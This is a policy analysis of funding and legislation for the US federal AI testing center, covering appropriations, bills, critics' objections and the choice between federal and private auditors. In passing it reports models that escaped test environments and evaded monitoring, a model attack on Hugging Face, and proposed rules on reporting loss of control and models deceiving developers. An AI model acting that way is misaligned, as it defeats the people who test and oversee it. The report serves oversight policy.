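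Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed, and he expected to have a better figure by the time the bill reached the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on expert hires, for the same reason. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, while Babin did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. Withdrawing the amendments makes sense as a way to keep a unanimous committee together, but the bill closest to passing would double the center's authorized size, even though the bill's sponsor thinks the center needs ten times its current budget.

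These bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless members pass them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committees would have to start over.

The table compares these amounts with what the center has received. It includes $4.3 million that NIST received in 2025 from the General Services Administration for IT modernization, probably from the Technology Modernization Fund, which that agency runs to help other agencies replace old computer systems. NIST's accounts don't connect the money to the center, and it shouldn't count as a regular part of the center's budget.

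| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | $4.3 million to NIST; center's share unclear | Transfer for IT modernization, probably from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2027 | $27 million | President's request |
| 2027 | About $2 million through December 11 | Stopgap funding at the 2026 rate |
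| 2027 | $10 million | Authorization in the American Leadership in AI Act |
| 2027–2029 | $100 million a year | Authorization in the draft Great American AI Act |
| 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Authorization in H.R. 9363 |

Senators from both parties have also pressed the White House. On October 13, Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House task force on advanced AI. They urged the administration to make sure the center, by then called CAISSI, has "both the budget and the technical expertise" to keep pace with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They cited tens of thousands of incidents that companies and researchers were examining, in which models had escaped test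 environments, evaded monitoring or behaved unexpectedly in other ways.

Rounds was one of the four senators who called for emergency AI funding in 2024. His new letter with Cantwell focuses much more on safety than the 2024 roadmap did, and it treats testing as a continuing job. The two senators also wanted the center to share the work with the Energy Department, its laboratories and qualified private testers. But the White House can only request a larger appropriation, as it already had for 2027, or move existing money.

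### Where the 2027 budget stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the Commerce, Justice and Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $725 million for research, not counting local projects chosen by members of Congress. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and close to the President's request. If the House also gave the center its $16 million increase, NIST's other research would have to shrink by about $135 million.

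The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its own bill six months later, on November 12. The bill would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, compared with the President's request of $854 million, according to the committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no separate figure for the center. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms and puts the whole bill at $81.1 billion, nearly $4 billion above the House committee's limit. The Senate's numbers leave more room for the center, but the two chambers still have to agree on a total.

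Until they do, the center has only stopgap money. At $10 million a year, that is about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. At the rate the President requested, it would be more than $5 million. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) describes stopgap exceptions for items including Navy shipbuilding and food for low-income seniors, but none for AI testing.

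Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee that the money will reach the center. A president can propose canceling funds so late in the fiscal year that the funds expire before Congress can respond, a tactic known as a pocket rescission. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, regretted that the stopgap did not restrict the tactic. The Stand Up for Science Foundation warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that without stronger protections the administration could keep delaying or redirecting research money. Obernolte and Trahan's plan to let the center keep its funds until it spends them would help, because a pocket rescission works only on money about to expire.

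### Money the center could get without a new appropriation

The administration can give the center more resources without waiting for Congress. The quickest way is to move money within NIST. Its 2026 research account holds about $844 million, excluding one-time projects, and shifting just over one percent of that would double the center's budget.

Congress has limited that option. The statement accompanying the 2026 bill sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but a maximum of $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. Such statements usually aren't legally binding, but an agency that ignores them can expect trouble with its next budget. A standing rule in the yearly spending bills also requires Commerce to notify the Appropriations Committees 15 days before it expands a program by more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less.

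Members of Congress also picked the projects that would receive $663 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for 2026. That left about $1.18 billion, barely more than the year before. A larger transfer to the center would therefore come out of NIST's regular work, including the AI standards and measurement research that helps the center design its tests.

The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund is another possible source. It holds money left over from the department's expired appropriations for one-time improvements to computer systems and buildings. The center could use it for secure servers or a sealed test network, but not to pay evaluators year after year. The fund's balance depends on how much the department's other bureaus leave unspent, and those bureaus also have old systems to replace.

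Other agencies could also pay the center to test models for them. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could pay for tests of whether a model helps people attack power grids. NIST already receives $1.5 million a year from the Justice Department for its work on law enforcement standards. Under the Economy Act, the general law on payments between agencies, an agency can buy only work that serves its own purposes, at roughly what the work costs. The center could run more tests but would have less say in which ones. It would also struggle to hire permanent staff with this money, since the other agency could stop paying once its own budget got tight.

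The center could borrow staff instead of money. Federal agencies can lend each other employees, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, national laboratories and some nonprofits lend theirs for up to two years, extendable to four. This fits Kratsios's idea of tours of duty and could bring in a biologist or hacking expert within months. But the act doesn't cover staff from private companies, which employ many of the people who know frontier models best. Borrowed experts also take their knowledge with them when they leave, and some may have ties to organizations with a stake in the results. The Young and Cantwell bill would require audits of temporary fellows, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft has a similar section.

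A NIST foundation would be a nonprofit that raises private money to support the agency, much as the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health supports medical research. It could pay for fellowships, prizes for better tests, or visiting researchers, and it could move faster than a federal agency. Congress has usually created such foundations by law, so setting one up could take as long as passing an ordinary bill. Donations can also vary widely from year to year. The most obvious donors are AI companies, which would then help pay for tests of their own models. Strict limits on their gifts would reduce that conflict of interest but leave the foundation with much less to spend.

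## The case against new federal spending

Opponents of new federal spending on AI safety include libertarians who want less government and civil rights groups that want more. Their four main objections are that the money would add to the deficit, that a well-funded testing center would turn into a regulator, that large AI companies would get most of the benefit, and that Congress would spend money to avoid passing binding rules. The objections about the deficit and large companies apply mainly to emergency funding in the billions. The other two also apply to a small permanent center, though they concern its legal powers more than its budget.

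### Cost and the emergency label

When the Senate roadmap came out in May 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason found it odd that senators from both parties wanted $32 billion a year for a technology that companies were already paying for. Its article, *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, cited a Goldman Sachs projection that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025. Londoño (2024) wrote *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap* for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against wasteful spending, and judged most items on the senators' list a poor use of taxpayers' money. Londoño wanted Congress to let companies deduct the full cost of research in the year they pay for it, and saw the roadmap as more industrial policy of a kind that had repeatedly failed.

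Neither piece says much about the emergency label, but the label strengthens the fiscal case against the spending because it lets appropriators add money for AI without cutting anything else. Senate budget resolutions have in the past described an emergency as something necessary, sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. The $32 billion was neither unforeseen nor temporary, since the 2021 commission had proposed it three years before the senators called it an emergency, and both groups meant it as a lasting level of spending. The senators used the label largely because, as Ambrose explained, the spending caps left little room for growth. A fiscal conservative would reply that the caps are meant to limit growth. In a passage that Reason quotes, the commission's leaders had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that it was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears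 of deficit spending".

The comparison with private spending is weaker than it looks, because companies spend mainly to build and run models they can sell. They also test those models, but they have an incentive to play down dangerous abilities in their own products and little reason to pay for tests of their competitors'. Very little of the $200 billion therefore buys what a public testing center would provide. The comparison is a stronger argument against the roadmap's funding for robotics or chip design, which companies might well have paid for anyway.

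A tax deduction has a similar limitation because it lowers the cost of research that companies have chosen to do. Londoño's alternative has been in place since Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the government still needs its own test results. Londoño approved of some items on the list, such as better government software, because they could save money later. Testing might also qualify if it prevented an expensive attack, though nobody can measure what a prevented attack would have cost.

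The administration has also shown that it can find large sums for AI without adding to the deficit. In July 2026 Kratsios pledged $5 billion from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies to promote AI in science, according to Kovac. Two percent of that is $100 million, the amount Obernolte thinks the testing center needs each year. But the White House plans to spend the $5 billion on research awards, datasets and facilities, and agencies will have to cut other research to pay for them.

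The fiscal objection is a strong argument against spending $29 billion a year in emergency money, but a weak one against expanding the center, because the center's budget can grow without an emergency designation.

### From testing to regulating

Ted Cruz led the opposition to the center in 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Before the committee voted on the Future of AI Innovation Act, Cruz filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). At the meeting, he said the bill would make permanent "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from large technology companies, MeriTalk reported. The committee approved the bill and accepted one of his amendments, which would have the White House warn agencies against AI guidance that ranks any race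 or sex above another.

In the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz argued that rich AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are, and that their former employees then take government jobs and write the rules. In his view, the companies welcome the new bureaucracy because it protects them from competitors. This is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that oversees it. Cruz thought this would push innovation to China. He also dismissed existential dangers from AI as "all theoretical", though he accepted that Congress could act against narrower risks such as cybersecurity flaws.

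Others have since made parts of the same case. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee in September 2025 that Congress must keep European-style regulation out of the United States. He quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", meaning that large companies can get through it and small ones can't. Kratsios made a narrower complaint in July 2025, saying that the government "kind of lost our way" when it used the safety institute to test for existential risks, and that NIST should return to standards and measurement science. He was objecting to some of the center's tests, and the administration later requested more money for the center.

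The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, gives the most persuasive account of how a testing program could turn into a regulator. Officials might at first approve a model only if it had safeguards against helping someone build a cyberweapon. A later administration could also require that the model produce nothing officials consider harmful, or ask the developer to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. A company that had accepted the first condition would find it hard to refuse the next. This argument holds even if the dangers are real and today's officials mean well. It also has some support from PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which reported in November that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

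The James Madison Institute supports CAISI's voluntary tests and offers them as the alternative to federal approval. A May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner takes a similar position, calling CAISI an "early alert system" and arguing that the government already has what it needs to work with the industry. These conservatives would object more to giving the center power to veto a model than to giving it a much larger budget.

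The bill's sponsors answered Cruz by noting that the institute's tests and standards were voluntary. Supporters in the industry used his argument about China to make the case for the institute. More than 45 technology organizations warned that without such an institute the United States "risks ceding leadership" to others that were developing their own tests and standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. In October 2024, the technology trade group ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that other countries might otherwise write the rules. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* adds that companies that rush untrustworthy models to market will scare customers away.

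Cruz could reply that support from technology companies is a sign of regulatory capture, but small companies backed the institute as well as large ones. Voluntary tests of the most advanced models also create no paperwork for start-ups that don't build them, and CAISI's assessments of Chinese models help the United States compete with China, which is one of his concerns.

Even when a test is voluntary, a company that sells to the government may feel unable to refuse it. Congress could also make the tests mandatory later, and a capable center would make that easier. These are valid objections even to a small center, but Congress can address them by limiting the center's powers in law, as Lieu's bill would. Keeping the budget small is a poor safeguard, because if Congress did make testing mandatory, companies would have to wait for an understaffed center to finish its tests.

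The same objection hardly applies to emergency research funding, since a grant program doesn't approve or block anything. *Reason* criticized the spending in the roadmap but welcomed how little regulation the senators had proposed.

### Public money for large companies

Critics of the technology industry objected mainly to the roadmap's lack of regulation. Technology companies had welcomed its light approach to regulation and its promise of federal money, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Five days after the senators published the roadmap, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates released a "shadow report" in response. Contributors included the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

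*Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a 2024 shadow report from Friends of the Earth, blames the process behind the senators' plan for its contents, a pledge of $32 billion in public money for AI research with no commitment to any rules. The senators held all nine of their forums in private, and 41 percent of the participants had ties to the technology industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together spent about $64 million on federal lobbying the year before. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups and took part in the discussions, told Roll Call that the plan dealt almost entirely with investment "needed to bolster Big Tech".

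Research grants to universities could still enrich large companies. Work on large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, which a few companies own, so a professor might spend much of a federal grant renting machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Kak and Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, warned that the $32 billion could further concentrate power in such "AI infrastructure providers". Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, objected in its *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that the senators didn't guarantee that the money wouldn't end up with the companies that already dominate AI.

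Congress never funded the plan, so these predictions can't be checked against actual spending. They are plausible, because the roadmap gave no dollar figures for its items and nothing in it would have stopped most of the money from going to cloud computing. Supporters of public research funding can point to the National AI Research Resource, which the senators also wanted to fund. Obernolte argues that without it, advanced AI research might happen only privately at large companies, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to write it into law, according to Roll Call. Both sides could be right, because if the program rents computing power from the big cloud companies, it will let more people do AI research and also increase those companies' revenue.

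The critics support some public spending on AI. In the shadow report, they ask lawmakers to prioritize "AI accountability tools and capacity building" so that someone can check what AI companies claim. That nearly describes a testing center. Lynn also thought that smart public investment could create alternatives to the largest companies. Their objection therefore counts against emergency billions for general research but supports a public testing center that AI companies don't control. The center would also have to buy computing power, but even at $100 million a year, its entire budget would be about 0.3 percent of $32 billion.

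These groups might still be disappointed with the center. They worry most about harms such as discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits, while the center concentrates on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. A larger budget wouldn't change that unless Congress or the administration gave the center a broader mission.

### Binding law before money

Many of the same critics object to starting with funding, whatever the amount. Kak and Myers West called the senators' proposals "no substitute for enforceable law" and wanted companies to show their products are safe before releasing them. GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI* described the roadmap as "more of a spending plan than a vision for real regulation".

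This objection applies to the testing center at any size. Suppose its evaluators find that a new model can break into a power company's network. The center's agreements with developers are voluntary, so the developer can release the model anyway and decline to share the next one. With ten times the budget, evaluators would find more such problems but would have no more power to act on them.

The critics also suspect that spending plans let Congress look busy. Kak and Myers West called the forums "a stalling tactic". The shadow report's timeline shows Schumer calling for urgent action from spring 2023 and then, in May 2024, releasing another framework without having brought a bill to the Senate floor. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI expert who had briefed the senators, told Roll Call, "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document". But Chowdhury thought the group was unlikely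 to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. If so, the senators didn't give up a law to publish a spending plan.

In the two and a half years since the $32 billion was announced, Congress has provided neither the money nor binding safety rules for frontier models. Withholding the money evidently doesn't make a law more likely. The spending can't have taken the place of a law, because it never happened, although announcing it may have eased the pressure to pass one.

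The best reply is that enforcing a safety law requires people who can test models. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would make large developers publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But without their own evaluators, officials would have to take a developer's word for how dangerous its model was, and would struggle to penalize a developer that had simply done poor tests.

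The draft also shows how funding the center could weaken AI law, because it would combine the money with a three-year block on state laws that regulate AI development. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said this would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". ARI also lobbies for a larger testing center, so its objection is to combining the money with the block. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces. Congress could avoid this by passing a separate bill for the center, such as H.R. 9363.

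### After the incidents of 2026

Cruz's position has changed more than that of any other prominent opponent. In September 2026 he was negotiating a safety bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these details from a Reuters report and says the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

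The talks followed OpenAI's July disclosure that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. But according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people with knowledge of the negotiations said the main motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Cruz had ridiculed this kind of warning in 2024.

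Two years after warning that the institute would lead to heavy regulation, Cruz was helping to draft a federal power to block models. The idea came from senators who were reacting to events, while the center's budget had stayed flat. That suggests that keeping the center small does little to prevent regulation.

Other Republicans were slower to act. The talks had stalled by September 29, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not be able to introduce a bill before the election. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

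The administration had begun to move toward AI oversight before the Hugging Face attack. It had promised to strip back oversight, but in June 2026 the President signed Executive Order 14409, which Liu (2026) describes as creating the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. The reviews are voluntary, which fits the position of the conservative groups that support testing without requiring approval. The request for $27 million also came before the attack. In September, President Trump was still largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026).

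By September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, although the industry had welcomed a light-touch approach in 2024. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also called for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", LaCasse reports. Anyone who still holds Cruz's old view could see this as a leading company asking for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

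People who already wanted binding law became more insistent. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack for a planned Senate investigation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

The incidents give fiscal critics less reason to reconsider. An attack by an AI model makes testing more urgent and could justify a modest supplemental appropriation for the center, since the need would be sudden. It does not strengthen the case for spending $32 billion a year, mostly on things other than testing.

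## Federal evaluators or hired auditors

Cruz and Klobuchar mainly disagree over who should run the safety tests, and that choice affects how much the government has to spend. If federal evaluators test every frontier model, Congress has to fund their salaries, computers and test networks. If developers have to hire private auditors, the developers pay for most of the testing, and the government needs only a smaller staff to approve the auditors and check their work.

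NIST's 2027 request works out to about $200,000 a year in pay and benefits for each new worker at the testing center. At that rate, putting ten federal evaluators in each of five companies would cost $10 million a year, not counting computing time. That equals the center's whole 2026 appropriation. Ten officials supervising private auditors would cost $2 million a year. But who employs the evaluators doesn't determine who pays for them. Congress could charge developers fees to fund federal evaluators, or pay private auditors with public money.

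### Bills that would have the government do the testing

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, would go furthest. It would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or begin using them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Testing before internal use matters because a company may use a new model on its own code long before selling it. Tests tied to public release would miss any harm the model did in that time.

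Under the draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a ban, officials would need to know how much of a company's research its models were doing, which is much easier to find out on site.

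The sponsors have not yet introduced the bill, and were still collecting comments from experts and the committees responsible when they published an outline on November 19. The outline also includes incident reports and civil penalties, and Jacobs called the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other provisions would start 18 months later. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide when to use the emergency power based mostly on voluntary tests.

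Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only frontier models reach that threshold, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not deploy its model, even for free, and would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

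The department's testers would attack each model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those of real attackers. They would also bring in outside evaluators where feasible, so private testers would have some role even in this program. However, the ban on deployment applies only to companies that don't take part in the program, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model even after a bad result.

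The senators leave that problem for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. The plan would include recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that sees superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone, welcomes the plan, which could propose a new agency. But MIRI warns that the United States can't remove the danger by watching only its own developers.

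The Energy Department's national laboratories have classified knowledge of nuclear weapons that the Commerce center would have to get from them. The department is also funded through a different annual spending bill, so a testing program there wouldn't compete with NIST for funds. But the program wouldn't increase the Commerce center's budget either, and the government could end up paying two agencies to build similar hacking tests.

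In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted by Solender). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its autumn recess, which ran until after the election.

### Bills that would rely on private auditors

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Representative Lori Trahan would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government approves to audit or test AI developers in place of its own staff. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent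 monitors within the AI companies". This idea is close to the SAFE AI Act's arrangement, except that the monitors would not need to be federal employees.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Obernolte introduced the original in July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The frontier-model section of their June draft became this separate bill seven weeks after the draft's release, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers' duties under the bill vary with their size and include independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports.

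A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and write the rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers would have to report stolen model weights, loss of control, and cases where a model makes a catastrophe much more likely by deceiving its developer to get around controls. They would not have to report deception during a test designed to look for it, which should keep routine test results from overwhelming the office.

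In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was pushing for a September committee vote and for new language on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's name on it, though she says they are still talking. The July version aimed to replace varying state rules with uniform national standards, while the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. That may be partly why Obernolte has not signed on.

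The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards, which could make the auditors' work harder. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the earlier June draft, that draft would have had the testing center decide how much risk was acceptable, in consultation with the White House science office and national security agencies. Without such a standard, two competent auditors could run the same tests on a model and disagree about whether it is safe.

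| Bill | Who tests | Power over a model | Timing | Sponsors and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Federal evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R); discussion draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Energy Department, with outside help where feasible | No deployment unless the developer takes part | Plan for permanent oversight within 360 days | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); introduced in 2025, sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
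| MONITOR Act | Approved private organizations | Government must approve each release | Early coverage gives no start date | Schiff (D); introduced December 3, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Approved private organizations | Government can block dangerous models | July version: 180 days to write the main rules | Trahan (D); revised after the bipartisan July version |

If every release needs the regulator's approval, an understaffed regulator delays every new model, so developers have a reason to lobby for a larger budget. If a release goes ahead unless the regulator blocks it, understaffing lets dangerous models through without delaying anyone, and developers lose nothing when Congress cuts the budget.

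None of these bills is likely to pass before the new Congress meets in January, and only the SAFE AI Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have sponsors from both parties.

### The accord with six companies

For now, private auditing is moving ahead without a law. On September 29, 2026, the White House published an executive order on superintelligence alongside an accord signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

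President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of three vice chairs, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

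The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But the leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

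The accord set no dates for its four commitments. On December 3 the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

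A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 will have met the auditing deadline, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies have only four weeks to choose an auditor, so they will probably hire firms they already know.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding. Trump's June executive order also says its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

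But the government does have binding power over AI models. On June 12, ten days after the President signed that order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this and other federal steps add up to a licensing system in practice.

Four members of Congress from both parties, including Obernolte, asked Commerce what legal authority and technical evaluations it had relied on, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Companies that signed the accord knew the government could restrict their models, which may make them take the promises more seriously. But no published standard specifies what would trigger a restriction, and the auditors they hire this month have none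 to test against.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want audits to be mandatory and independent, and the government to set the standards. They don't specify in the letter whether the auditors should be federal employees, so both the SAFE AI Act and a strict version of private auditing could satisfy them.

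### When a company pays its own auditor

The usual worry about private auditing is that an auditor who depends on a company for income will go easy on it. Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually direct evidence on this. The state requires certain polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions each year, and the factories used to choose and pay those auditors themselves.

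*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator that tested a different arrangement. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

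Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to know how much each one helped.

The problem could be worse with AI companies than with these factories. An auditor in Gujarat could find hundreds of other clients, but an AI auditor has about five or six frontier developers to work for, so losing even one would seriously hurt its business.

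Leniency is also harder to detect in AI testing. A second measurement can expose an auditor who reports a false smoke reading, but an AI auditor can make a model look safer without reporting any false numbers, just by spending less time on elicitation.

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out bonuses for good results, but an auditor on a flat fee still wants the company to hire it again.

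Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The July version of that act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on whether the auditors were independent. Such a report could expose a pattern of lenient audits, but only after companies had released the models.

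Supporters of private auditing expect competition to keep auditors honest. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. That could work for common harms, such as a customer service agent that keeps making costly mistakes, because a careless auditor would soon have a bad record. It works less well for catastrophes, because a careless auditor could go years before one happened. If developers choose their auditors during those years, the most lenient auditor may well win the most business.

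Congress could copy much of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a common fund, the Commerce Department would assign the auditors, and federal evaluators would repeat some of the tests. Developers would probably object to sharing their most valuable secrets with a firm they had not chosen. The government could partly address this by letting them reject an auditor that also worked for a competitor.

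Federal evaluators don't depend on a developer for their pay, but they can have conflicts of interest too. Someone who spends two years inside a company may become friendly with its staff and hope to work there next, at a much higher salary. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before taking a job at one they had tested. But a waiting period would make the center's hiring problem worse.

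### Who has the skills

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) expects private auditors to keep up with the technology better than officials could. Its fact sheet on the June draft describes them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to draw on the same technologies as the developers. They can certainly pay more than the government and hire faster, but they would recruit from the same small group of people who know how to test frontier models, many of whom work for the developers.

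The government has an advantage in tests that involve secrets. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs to know which of the model's answers are correct, and much of that information is classified. Private staff can get security clearances, though that takes time, and the government would still need its own experts to prepare the tests. Hacking tests suit private auditors better because the tests mostly use ordinary software.

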